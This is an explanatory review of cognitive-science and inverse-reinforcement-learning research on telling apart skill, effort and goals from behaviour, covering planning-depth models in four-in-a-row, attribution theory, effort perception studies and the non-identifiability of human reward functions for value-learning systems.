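### Could depth be hidden knowledge?

Jacob and colleagues gave every chess player the same heuristic, so their model had to represent better judgement as more search. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted each player's heuristic separately, which removes the most obvious cause of confusion between judgement and search. To see whether any confusion remained, they refitted the model with one component removed at a time and checked whether the estimates of the others shifted to make up for it. They found no confusion between planning depth and the feature weights. Playing strength also correlated with depth and with oversights in all 22 alternative versions of the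 model they could test this way.

A more direct test would be to simulate players with known settings and see whether the fitting method recovers them. The researchers could not do this because it needed too much computation. Fitting the model to one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

The checks also apply only to features in the model. Suppose a player learns to recognize at a glance an arrangement of pieces that leads to a forced win in three moves. If the arrangement isn't on the model's list of features, the model can reproduce the move only by searching far enough to find the win, so the player's new knowledge will look like deeper search. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such features, although they found no sign that adding more would change the result. The list is probably nearly complete for four-in-a-row, but nobody could write a comparable one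 for chess or most everyday decisions.

The model's estimates of depth also depend on its assumption about when people stop searching. It estimates a depth of four to six steps for most players, which is more than they report. The simulated player stops at random, so it often keeps searching after the choice is clear. When the researchers added a rule that ended the search once further thought was unlikely to change the decision, the estimated depths were lower. They could not determine from people's moves alone how strict this rule should be. Estimated depth increased with expertise across a range of settings, so comparisons between players are more trustworthy than the number of steps estimated for any one player.

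### Children and adults

If judgement and search are separate abilities, they might develop at different ages. In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues had 156 people aged 8 to 25 each play 35 games against computer opponents whose strength adjusted to theirs, then fitted the same model.

Heuristic quality improved most between childhood and early adolescence, while planning depth kept rising into adulthood. The feature drop rate did not change with age. The significant predictors of playing strength also differed by age group: heuristic quality alone at ages 8 to 12, heuristic quality and oversights at 13 to 17, and depth and oversights at 18 to 25.

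This is the best evidence for treating judgement and search as separate. A ten-year-old who plays badly is likely to have misjudged what the pieces are worth, and a twenty-year-old is more likely to have stopped searching too soon. But the participants at each age were different people, so we can only infer the order in which any one child develops these abilities.

The older participants' greater planning depth is less clearly a skill. They took longer over each move, whereas the adults who practised in the laboratory became faster, so some of the increase in depth with age could come from patience. Ma and colleagues asked participants how impulsive they were and how much they thought about the future, but after allowing for age, they found that neither answer was related to the model's measures.

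The four comparisons produce different combinations of changes:

| Comparison | Time per move | Planning depth | Oversights | Heuristic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laboratory sessions | Slightly less | Greater | Fewer | Slightly worse |
| 100 games on the app | No slower | Greater | Fewer | Better |
| Longer time limits | More | Greater | More | No clear change |
| Older participants (8 to 25) | More | Greater | No clear change | Better, mostly by early adolescence |

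Depth increased in every row, but heuristic quality improved in only two, which supports at least separating search from judgement. Oversights need a separate parameter because they became rarer in some cases, more common in others and neither in the rest as depth increased. Depth can also rise whether people spend more time or less, so an observer who wants to infer effort must separate search speed from time spent. This gives four quantities (heuristic quality, oversight rate, search speed and time spent), of which only time spent is clearly effort.

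### Damage to the brain

Researchers can also ask whether a brain injury harms one part of planning and spares the others. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain, often makes it hard to organize everyday errands. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) compared ten patients with this damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people of similar age. Everyone played 40 games of four-in-a-row.

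The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was −66, compared with 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy group. (Only differences between ratings matter, so a negative rating has no special meaning.) The ventromedial patients also overlooked more features than either other group, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.

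The evidence about the other two measures is weaker. The patients planned less deeply than those with damage elsewhere (p = 0.013), but the difference from healthy people was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.073). Their heuristics were not significantly worse than those of the other patients (p = 0.072) or the healthy group (p = 0.078), but these p-values are almost the same as the one for depth against healthy people. With only ten patients, the study gives good evidence that the damage impairs attention, but it does not show that the damage reduces planning depth while leaving heuristic quality intact.

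Low motivation is an unlikely explanation for the oversights, because the two groups of patients had nearly identical scores on a questionnaire about apathy. The shallower planning is more ambiguous. Holton and colleagues mention that it could come from difficulty imagining the future or from caring less about distant rewards. Difficulty imagining the future would be a lack of competence, while caring less about distant rewards would reduce the benefit of planning and so how much effort it is worth.

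The same problem arose in a simpler task, which Holton and colleagues had given to 49 patients and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between two colours and then between two shapes, and planning across both steps would have helped them find the shape that was rewarded most often. None of the groups showed significant signs of planning. They may have been unable to plan in this task. But they may also have been able to plan and not bothered, since earlier research had found that planning in tasks of this kind brings little more reward than repeating choices that were rewarded before.

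### Fitting depth to the problem

The four-in-a-row studies give each person an average planning depth. People also adjust how far ahead they plan from one problem to the next, as Eluchans and colleagues found using 90 puzzles played on a phone. In each puzzle, the player had 60 seconds to draw a path on a grid that collected all the gems, of which there were four to eight, without visiting any point twice. Faster solutions earned more points. Players could solve some puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem, but in others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a route through several gems before setting off.

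The researchers built eight simple planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead. Each planner found the shortest route through that many gems, followed it and then planned again. A puzzle's required depth was the smallest number of gems a planner had to consider to solve it. The researchers compared the planners with 65 people, using the number of gems each person collected before first turning back. In every group of puzzles, the planner with exactly the required depth was most often the best match for people. Letting the depth vary between puzzles also described people better than any fixed depth.

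This suggests that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. But anyone who solves a puzzle without turning back will tend to resemble a planner that can solve it, whatever method they used. Eluchans and colleagues do not claim that people use these planners, and say they do not know how people settle on a depth. People might judge the difficulty at first glance, or plan a short way and extend the plan until it works. The analysis also included only the 65 most persistent of 160 recruits, those who attempted at least 80 puzzles.

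The pattern of planning depths was the same in the half of the puzzles where the points were doubled. This makes sense for puzzles with a required depth, even if depth is a kind of effort and people generally try harder when there is more to gain. Suppose a solution is worth 10 units of effort, planning takes 1 unit for each gem considered, and the puzzle requires a depth of 5. Planning five gems ahead gives a net benefit of 5. Planning four ahead wastes 4 units, and planning six ahead takes 1 more unit without adding any benefit. Doubling the value of the solution raises the net benefit to 15, but five is still the best depth. In this example, an observer could not tell from a person's planning depth how much they wanted the points.

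People were less reliable on the harder puzzles. When the researchers allowed for random moves, the proportion of random moves needed to match people's behaviour rose with the planning depth a puzzle required (correlation 0.6). A single noise setting fitted to easy puzzles would therefore overestimate people's reliability on hard ones. A planner that sometimes moved completely at random also fitted better than one that chose between routes with a Boltzmann formula. The case for adjustable depth was weaker in this version of the analysis, because a noisy planner that always looked eight gems ahead did about as well as one that adapted its depth.

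Some other evidence suggests that people adjust how far ahead they plan. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* (2025) reports that people initially plan less far ahead when changing the plan later will be hard, and further ahead when it will be easy. It explains this as an attempt to keep the total effort of planning down.

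Planning depth therefore depends on the problem as well as on the person. If a puzzle requires looking only one gem ahead, an observer has no reason to think that someone who looks one gem ahead is unskilled or not trying. To learn how far a person can plan, the observer has to watch them on a problem where a shorter plan would fail.

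## Do observers judge skill and effort separately?

Researchers needed a detailed model and many recorded moves to separate judgement from search in four-in-a-row. Everyday observers have much less information, yet they readily say that someone failed for lack of ability or lack of effort. How people explain behaviour is a separate question from how they plan, and their explanations could be wrong. But people infer goals from behaviour all the time, so their methods are worth knowing for anyone building a machine to do the same.

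### "Can" and "try"

The psychologist Fritz Heider described this kind of everyday reasoning in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Whether someone manages to row across a lake depends on their ability, the wind and waves, and how hard they try. In Heider's account, "can" compares the person's ability with the difficulty of the task, while "try" covers both what the person intends and how much they exert themselves. Ability and exertion combine more like multiplication than addition, since a strong rower who makes no effort gets nowhere. A rower who stays near the shore may therefore be weak or idle, or may only have meant to fish.

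In the 1970s Bernard Weiner developed these ideas into an attribution theory of success and failure. According to the theory, people explain results mainly by ability, effort, the difficulty of the task and luck. Ability and effort both belong to the person, but people see ability as lasting and largely uncontrollable, and effort as changeable and controllable. Someone who blames a failure on low ability will therefore expect more failures, while someone who blames it on low effort will think the person could do better, and may be annoyed with them. In a 1970 experiment by Weiner and Andy Kukla, people acting as teachers gave the most credit to pupils who succeeded through effort despite low ability, and were harshest on able pupils who failed without trying.

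More recent findings are mostly consistent with this. The scoping review *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* describes an experiment in which people worked harder to make up for a partner who seemed to lack ability, and eased off when the partner seemed able but unmotivated. Another experiment, with four-person teams, found no such difference. *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, by Xiang, Landy and colleagues, found that people's decisions about bonuses depend on how willing the recipient is to exert effort.

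People clearly care whether skill or effort explains a person's behaviour when they know, or think they know, which one does. Inferring the explanation from behaviour alone is harder.

### What a costly action reveals

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out a theory of how people do this in 2016, which they called the naive utility calculus. Observers assume that an agent weighs the reward of reaching a state S against the cost of the action A that leads there, and acts to maximize

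U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

An observer who sees the action can work backwards to the reward and the cost with Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

How hard an action is depends on the agent as well as the situation. Climbing a flight of stairs is harder for someone with a bad knee, so their climbing it is stronger evidence that they wanted what was at the top.

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether babies reason like this. In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated character approach two companions in turn, with a barrier in the way each time. To reach one companion, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. If jumping the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first companion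 must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second between 2 and 3.

The infants then saw the character choose between the two companions with nothing in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the companion it had done less to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

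A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. A second experiment used ramps of different steepness, and a third used gaps of different widths, after the infants had seen a ball fall into each gap and shatter. Both gave the same result. Across all 80 infants, looking times averaged 27.0 and 21.6 seconds. The number of successful approaches and the duration of the jumps were equal for the two companions, so neither can explain the preference the infants expected.

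This is good evidence that people connect effort with value before they can walk or talk. It provides little evidence about how they judge skill, because each infant compared two choices by the same character, whose abilities stayed the same. An observer comparing two characters would also need to know how easily each one jumps. The effort was also physical, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants treat the mental effort of planning the same way.

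### Inferring strength and effort from the same result

Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People’s Competence*, extended this kind of model to include what people are able to do. In their first experiment, 50 participants watched pairs of contestants try to lift a heavy box. Each contestant tried alone for $10, then alone for $20, and then the two tried together for $20 each. Participants knew that the box always weighed the same and that a contestant of strength 5, on a scale from 1 to 10, could just lift it with full effort. A single contestant therefore succeeds if

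strength × effort ≥ 5

where effort runs from 0 to 1. This is Heider's multiplication with numbers in it. A contestant of strength 10 needs only half effort.

Raising the reward helps separate strength from effort, because it can change only the effort. Suppose full effort costs a contestant the equivalent of $16 and smaller efforts cost proportionately less. For $10, a contestant should make at most 62.5% effort, which lifts the box only if their strength is at least 8. For $20, full effort is worthwhile, so a strength of 5 is enough. A contestant who fails for $10 and succeeds for $20 must have a strength of at least 5 but below 8, and could have lifted the box the first time with full effort. One who fails both times has a strength below 5. An observer who saw only the $10 attempt could not tell these two contestants apart.

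Participants rated each contestant's strength after every round, rated effort whenever the box went up, and estimated the chance of success before the second and third rounds. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman compared their estimates for the joint lift with three models of how partners set their effort:

- In the solitary model, each contestant puts in as much effort as they would alone.
- In the compensatory model, each assumes the other will try as hard as possible, and only makes up the difference.
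- In the joint effort model, each works out how much the other is likely to contribute, allowing for the fact that the other is doing the same, and the two settle on efforts that work well together.

The simpler models have odd consequences. Two people who are each too weak to lift the box alone have no reason to try if they act as though they were alone, even when they could lift it together. Two strong people may also fail to lift it if each relies on the other.

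Participants gave the pair a substantial chance of a joint lift even when both contestants had failed every time alone, and a higher chance when they had succeeded more often alone. Only the joint effort model predicted both patterns. Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, repeated the experiment with 50 new participants and found the same patterns, and again only the joint effort model predicted both. When both contestants had always failed alone, the new participants put the chance of a joint lift at 43% on average (95% confidence interval 34% to 53%).

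That is fairly cautious, since if the contestants' strengths were spread evenly between 1 and 5 and both tried their hardest, they would succeed about 72% of the time. The new participants also rated a pair's chances slightly lower when one contestant had lifted the box twice than when that contestant had lifted it only for the larger reward. Zimmerman suggests a variant of the joint effort model might explain this.

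The box experiment shows that people can reason about ability and effort together when they know how the two combine, how difficult the task is and what the reward is. Someone watching a person plan a route or a chess move usually knows none of these exactly. The participants also weren't part of the team. They judged stick figures whose success didn't affect any task of their own, as Zimmerman notes in the presentation *Thinking About Collaborators* (2025).

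### When people hold back on purpose

Effort is harder to interpret when people know that someone is judging them. A student who puts off revising can blame a bad mark on tiredness, and will look even cleverer for a good one. Psychologists call this self-handicapping, and it relies on two principles of attribution theory that Harold Kelley described in 1973. Observers give less weight to one cause of a result when another plausible cause is present, and more weight to a cause that produced the result despite an obstacle.

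Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026), in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, express this in a model where only a fraction f of a person's competence θ goes into a task of difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (f·θ − d − b)))

Here k controls how sharply the chance of success rises, and b shifts the point at which it reaches one half. An observer who knows f can use Bayes' rule to estimate θ from a success or a failure. A naive observer does only this, while a sophisticated observer also considers what sort of person would choose that f, and so learns something from the choice before seeing the result.

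An experiment with 400 people tested the theory using an imaginary quiz show. Contestants answered 20 questions and needed 8 correct answers to pass, but could choose in advance to handicap themselves by having only a random 10 of their answers marked. A contestant who gets 40% of questions right passes about 58% of the time with 20 answers marked, but only about 1% of the time with 10. One who gets 90% right still passes about 93% of the time with 10, and one who gets 10% right will almost certainly fail either way. Participants playing the contestants chose the handicap most often when they were very weak or very strong, as the theory predicts. Judges thought contestants who failed with a handicap were more competent than those who failed without one, but the difference was smaller when the judges knew that the contestants had chosen the handicap.

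The contestants still had to answer all 20 questions, so the handicap was not a reduction in effort. Holding back effort would have a similar effect on the result, but it raises a problem for goal inference. The student who didn't revise may care so much about seeming clever that they would rather not find out how well they could do. An observer who assumes people try harder for things they value would conclude that the student doesn't care about the exam.

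### What one answer says about a person

Other research leaves effort out and asks how well people judge competence alone. Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, gave participants one trivia question and told them whether a particular person had answered it correctly. Participants then predicted how that person would do on other questions on the same theme. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct answer is

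P(success) = Φ((θ − d) / ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and ε is the amount of luck involved. When competence equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

How much an observer should learn from one answer depends on the difficulty of the question. Suppose competence in the population is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 1. A correct answer to a question of difficulty 2 raises the best estimate of the person's competence from 0 to about 1.32, while a correct answer to a question of difficulty −2 raises it only to 0.11. A wrong answer lowers the estimate more when the question is easy, to −1.32 for the question of difficulty −2. Participants' predictions were accurate and fitted this model better than they fitted simple rules of thumb. Participants were also good at choosing which questions would reveal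 most about someone's knowledge.

A companion study, *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy* (Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues), found much the same for mental arithmetic. In its first experiment, 224 people learned whether someone had solved one problem within 30 seconds, then predicted how that person would do on 14 other problems. The Bayesian model accounted for 89% of the variation in their average predictions. A rule that placed the person's skill a fixed distance above or below the difficulty of the observed problem accounted for 59%, and a rule that used the difficulty only as an upper or lower limit accounted for 39%. Participants who were bad at arithmetic also predicted well.

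These models have no term for effort. Someone who could have solved the problem but didn't bother counts as less competent or unlucky. This omission is probably harmless in a quiz where nearly everyone tries, but the models' good fit there does not show that people ignore effort where it varies.

### How observers interpret time

Time is the most obvious clue to how much someone is thinking, although slow thinkers and people with harder problems take longer too.

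Székely and Michael (2023), in *Perceiving others’ cognitive effort through movement*, asked 462 people to rate, from 1 (effortless) to 7 (effortful), how much effort a partner had spent deciphering captchas, the strings of blurry characters that websites use to block automated programs. Participants never saw the captchas, only asterisks that appeared as the partner supposedly typed each character.

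In the first experiment, participants rated longer captchas and slower typing as more effortful. Slower typing also takes more total time, so the second experiment compared captchas of different lengths solved in the same time. Only time had a consistent effect across both experiments. The number of characters and the typing speed mattered in some conditions, and the direction of their effects varied. Participants thought faster typing took more effort when the partner took 8.7 seconds, but thought slower typing did when the partner took 17.5 seconds.

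People tend to take a longer time as a sign of more mental effort, at least when they can't see the problem. Székely and Michael did not ask whether participants also thought the slow partner was less able, or test whether the ratings were accurate. They asked how much effort the captcha had taken, which depends on how demanding it was for that person and may have nothing to do with how willing they were to try.

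The second arithmetic experiment by Mercier and colleagues tested whether people use time to judge competence. The 354 participants learned whether someone had solved a problem within a limit of either 20 or 40 seconds. A tighter limit should count in the person's favour, because it makes a success more impressive and a failure more excusable. In the participants' own results, people who solved a problem under the tighter limit had about 1.7 times the odds of solving another, compared with people who solved the same problem under the looser limit. Among people who failed the problem, the odds were about twice as high for those who had the tighter limit. But participants' predictions hardly changed with the limit, and the differences were not statistically significant.

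Mercier and colleagues suggest that people may treat speed as too ambiguous to rely on, or that it added little to what they already knew. The design could also explain the result, because participants predicted whether the person would solve the new problems under the same time limit as before. Someone who had succeeded under a 20-second limit would seem more skilled, but would also have only 20 seconds for each new problem, and the two effects could cancel out. The participants' own results did not have this complication, since everyone had 40 seconds for the problems being predicted. The limit also doesn't show how quickly someone answered, because a person with 40 seconds may have finished in five.

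Observers also use rewards as a clue to effort. Rollwage, Pannach and colleagues (2020), in *Judgments of effort exerted by others are influenced by received rewards*, had 51 people take turns with a partner at pushing a ball up a virtual ramp by tapping two keys quickly. Participants thought a turn had taken more effort when it earned more money, and this influence was stronger when they judged their partner than when they judged themselves. The inference was sensible because steeper ramps paid more on average. But the payment varied randomly at each difficulty level, so participants judged the same tapping as more effortful when it happened to pay more.

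People can still be reasonably accurate about effort. In an experiment reported in *Effort Perception is Made More Accurate with More Effort* (Ibbotson, Hauert and Walker, 2019), participants correctly judged whether a computer-controlled partner was doing more or less than its share 78.6% of the time. They were better at detecting when it did less than when it did more.

An observer may sometimes be able to interpret a person's actions without separating skill from effort, by learning what is normal for that person. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn an individual's peculiar way of moving and discount it when they interpret what the individual is doing. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement as part of a goal depended more on how efficient it was for that individual than on how efficient it was in absolute terms. For example,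 a detour suggests an errand if the person normally walks straight, but means little if they always wander. The observer doesn't need to know whether the wanderer has a poor sense of direction or is just relaxed. But this baseline may mislead the observer when circumstances change. If the wanderer is late for a train, a relaxed one will probably start walking straight, and one with no sense of direction won't.

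### Seeing the goal behind a mistake

Alanqary and colleagues asked observers to infer goals from failed plans, which none of these studies did. They used the planning agent with a heuristic and a limited search budget, and added occasional slips. Their first experiment used mazes with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. After exclusions, 18 people watched 16 animations that paused at intervals, and at each pause they chose the gem or gems that the agent most likely wanted. They earned more money for better guesses. In some animations the agent acted perfectly. In others it took a few wrong steps, had to go back for a key it had overlooked, or used up its keys and locked itself out permanently.

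In one of the lockouts, the agent wastes a key on the first door on its way to the red gem. As soon as the door opened, the human observers recognized that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never reach it. The full model also inferred the red gem at that point. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

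In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and judged which word it was. The agent sometimes buried a block it would need later, dropped or picked up the wrong block, or began to misspell the word. When it had stacked "paer", observers were already confident that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model gave more weight to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

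Alanqary and colleagues compared the average human judgement with the full model, versions that left out one kind of mistake, and the Boltzmann model. They chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the human judgements.

| Animations | Mazes | Block words |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full model best (r = 0.87) | Full model best (r = 0.86) |
| Mistaken plans | Full model best | Full model slightly behind others; Boltzmann model also did well |
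| Mistaken actions | Full model slightly behind the models with action mistakes only | Full model slightly behind others |
| Mistaken goals | Not included | Full model best |

The full model's advantage comes from mistakes that noise in single actions can't reproduce. In the block task, most bad plans took only one or two actions to undo, so the Boltzmann model could account for them as slips. This supports using a richer model mainly where a planning error has lasting consequences.

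The Boltzmann model also needed very different inverse temperatures to fit the two tasks, 0.125 in the mazes and 2 in the block task. At 0.125, a step towards the goal is only about 1.3 times as likely as a step directly away from it, which is a poor description of a competent walker. The full model kept the same distribution of search budgets in both tasks, with an average of 18 states, but its search noise fell from 0.5 in the mazes to 0.02 in the block task. The researchers tried only two values for each of these settings, so the matching budgets are not strong evidence that observers expect the same amount of planning in every task.

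The correlations compare averages, so they don't show that any one person reasons like the model. They also ignore scale, so a model that was consistently too confident could have an equally high correlation. And because the researchers designed the animations around the kinds of mistake in their model, the results don't show how common those mistakes are in real life.

The researchers removed limited planning altogether in one version of the model, but no version changed only the heuristic or only the budget. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether observers judge skill and effort separately. An observer might believe that the agent at the locked door never thinks about keys, or that it would have thought of them with a little more patience, and would guess the same gem either way. The experiment therefore shows that people allow for bad planning, but not that they have separate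 ideas of a planner's skill and effort.

An experiment could test this by having observers watch one agent fail after a hurried start and another fail after a long pause, then predict how well each would do on a new maze if given plenty of time. If they expected only the hurried agent to improve, they would be judging skill and effort separately.

Alanqary and colleagues asked observers whether a mistake had occurred in the last two animations. Observers never reported a mistake when there was none, and they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% in the block task. But in the block task they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time. People can evidently infer the right goal without being able to say which actions were mistaken.

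### Should a machine judge people as people do?

A system built for value learning could be modelled on human observers, who infer goals well from little evidence and recognize what someone wanted after a failure that would mislead a Boltzmann observer. But people's use of the distinction between skill and effort does not make it correct. Observers in these experiments inferred more effort when a turn happened to bring a high reward, and judged mental effort largely by how long the person took. A system trained to reproduce their judgements would learn these habits along with the useful ones. Establishing whether skill and effort explain a person's behaviour requires evidence of how that person plans.

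Distinguishing skill from effort may still help a system use what people say about themselves. "I wasn't really trying" means that the person's choices are a poor guide to what they could do with more thought, while "I've never been any good at this" means that more thought may not help much. A system that could not represent the difference would have no good way to use this information. Either remark could greatly reduce how much the system needs to observe, though the research on self-handicapping is a reason not to trust such remarks completely.

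Whether observers judge skill and effort separately could also matter for assistance. If a program takes over someone's task, they may be grateful if they found it too hard and insulted if they were simply taking their time. People's reactions to help depend partly on what they think the helper believes about them, so a system would benefit from knowing how they distinguish "can't" from "didn't try", even if its own model of their planning distinguishes the two differently.

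## Can skill, effort and goals be told apart from behaviour?

People can often infer someone's goal from a failed plan, but they rely on assumptions about how others think. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that without such assumptions, a person's reward function is not identifiable from behaviour, meaning that even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation could not determine it uniquely.

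### Any behaviour fits any goal

The proof treats a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) that could have produced it, meaning p(R) = π.

Every possible reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Suppose someone always leaves a building by the left exit. All of these explanations fit:

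| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Takes the exit with the higher reward |
| −10 | −8 | Takes the exit with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |
| 1 | 0 | Takes the exit with the higher reward |

Most people would accept the rewards of 10 and 8. Reversing their signs describes a person who dislikes the left exit more, but who pursues their goals so badly that they always choose what they like least. Any pair of planner p and reward R can be reversed this way. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, then −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. The rewards of 1 and 0 come from another general method, which assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so nothing they do counts as a mistake.

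A machine that optimised the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the machine's regret is at least half the worst possible. Observing the person in more situations does not help, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit what they do in all of them.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

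Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not rule out the strange or reversed pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so any pair that fits must contain a full description of the behaviour and cannot be much simpler than π itself. The strange explanations consist of π and a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward", so they are among the simplest available. Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

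"About as simple" leaves room for a small difference in program length, which could matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But the argument gives no reason to think that the true pair is the shorter one, since each pair is the reverse of the other. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

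Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the strange explanations. Such an account would have to record the exact strength of every bias and explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it were false, an observer could not use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

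### How much must an observer assume?

Mindermann and Armstrong give an example in which both explanations are fairly sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she calls because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the unlikely hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice acts rationally under either.

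Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the test most people would use, watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, already relies on many assumptions about her. They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from behaviour alone. With a few minimal assumptions of this kind, a machine might infer the rest from enough data.

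Russell's assumption of minimal rationality, that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, excludes the reversed explanation, because a person with two exits in plain view would not keep choosing the one they liked less. It does not exclude the explanation that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, because by that standard they always make the obvious choice. An observer also needs an assumption about goals, such as that people care about a few outcomes and not about making a particular movement in every situation.

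Current methods add their own assumptions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer both a reward function and how far ahead people look, using recordings of people crossing a simulated road or overtaking on a simulated motorway. They assume that the reward stays the same while planning depth varies with the situation. Their method predicted 64.7% of actions in the road-crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. These results are good evidence that the model describes behaviour better, but weaker evidence that it correctly separates the effects of goals and foresight, since other combinations of the two could predict the same actions.

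### When the planner is known, or nearly right

Even an observer who knows the planner may not be able to recover the reward. Someone who always chooses the best exit will act the same way whether the two exits are worth 10 and 8 or 10 and 1. The difference matters if the best exit closes and a new one worth 5 opens, because the person should then use the exit worth 8 in the first case and the new exit in the second.

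Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much of this ambiguity remains when people are optimal, Boltzmann-rational or follow a maximum-entropy policy. They call a reward function partially identifiable when behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a reward of 3 for entering the lobby and a penalty of 3 for leaving it doesn't change which route is best, because the two cancel out over any journey through the lobby (if the person doesn't discount later rewards). Observing the same person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, provided the observer is right about the planner.

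Skalse and Abate also ask what happens when the observer is slightly wrong about the planner. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the three models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. A calculation with two exits shows why the kind of departure matters. If a fraction x of people choose the left exit, a Boltzmann observer infers that it is worth more by

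log(x / (1 − x)) / β

Using the same wrong β for every choice does little harm here, because it changes the size of the inferred difference but not which exit ranks higher. But if β changes with effort, someone who thinks harder about one of two equally important choices may pick the better option 88% of the time in that choice and 73% in the other. An observer who holds β at 0.5 will then infer a difference of 4 for the first choice and 2 for the second.

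Small departures can also cause large errors. When β is 0.5, a rise from 99% to 99.9% in the probability of choosing one exit increases the inferred difference between the exits from 9.2 to 13.8. A fall from 51% to 49% hardly changes the size of the difference, but it reverses which exit seems better.

### A person who is still learning

People often don't know what they like until they have tried it, so their competence changes while an observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards the learner receives, and compares two assumptions about the learner.

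The weaker assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average gap between the learner's reward and the reward from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that the learner prefers whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's regret.

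No method can guarantee much more than that. Suppose a diner orders soup every day. The diner has no regret if soup is worth 1 and every other dish is worth 0, or if all dishes are equally good. Any estimate must be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, and observing more soup orders will not improve it.

If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, its mistakes reveal the rest of its preferences. It chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. The observer can therefore estimate the differences between rewards by taking the logarithm of each action's frequency and dividing by β. If β is 1 and a diner chooses soup 60% of the time, fish 30% and salad 10%, soup is worth log(60/30), or about 0.69, more than fish, and fish is worth about 1.10 more than salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average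 error of this method shrinks to zero if the learner improves fast enough and keeps taking every action reasonably often.

The observer has to know β and can recover only the differences between rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not describe bounded rationality well. The extra information about preferences therefore comes from a strong assumption about how people make mistakes.

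### Limiting effort to reveal skill

Skill and effort can be hard to separate even when the observer knows the goal. In the simple model of effort, a person with skill s who spends effort e succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−s·e). Someone with a skill of 2 who spends 0.5 units of effort succeeds 63% of the time, as does someone with a skill of 0.5 who spends 2 units. An observer who saw only the results of a thousand attempts by each could estimate that s·e is about 1, but could not tell which person had more skill.

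Now suppose nobody can spend more than 0.5 units. The person with a skill of 2 still succeeds 63% of the time, but the person with a skill of 0.5 succeeds only 22% of the time. A few attempts may be enough to tell them apart, since six successes in ten are about 27 times as probable for the more skilled person as for the other.

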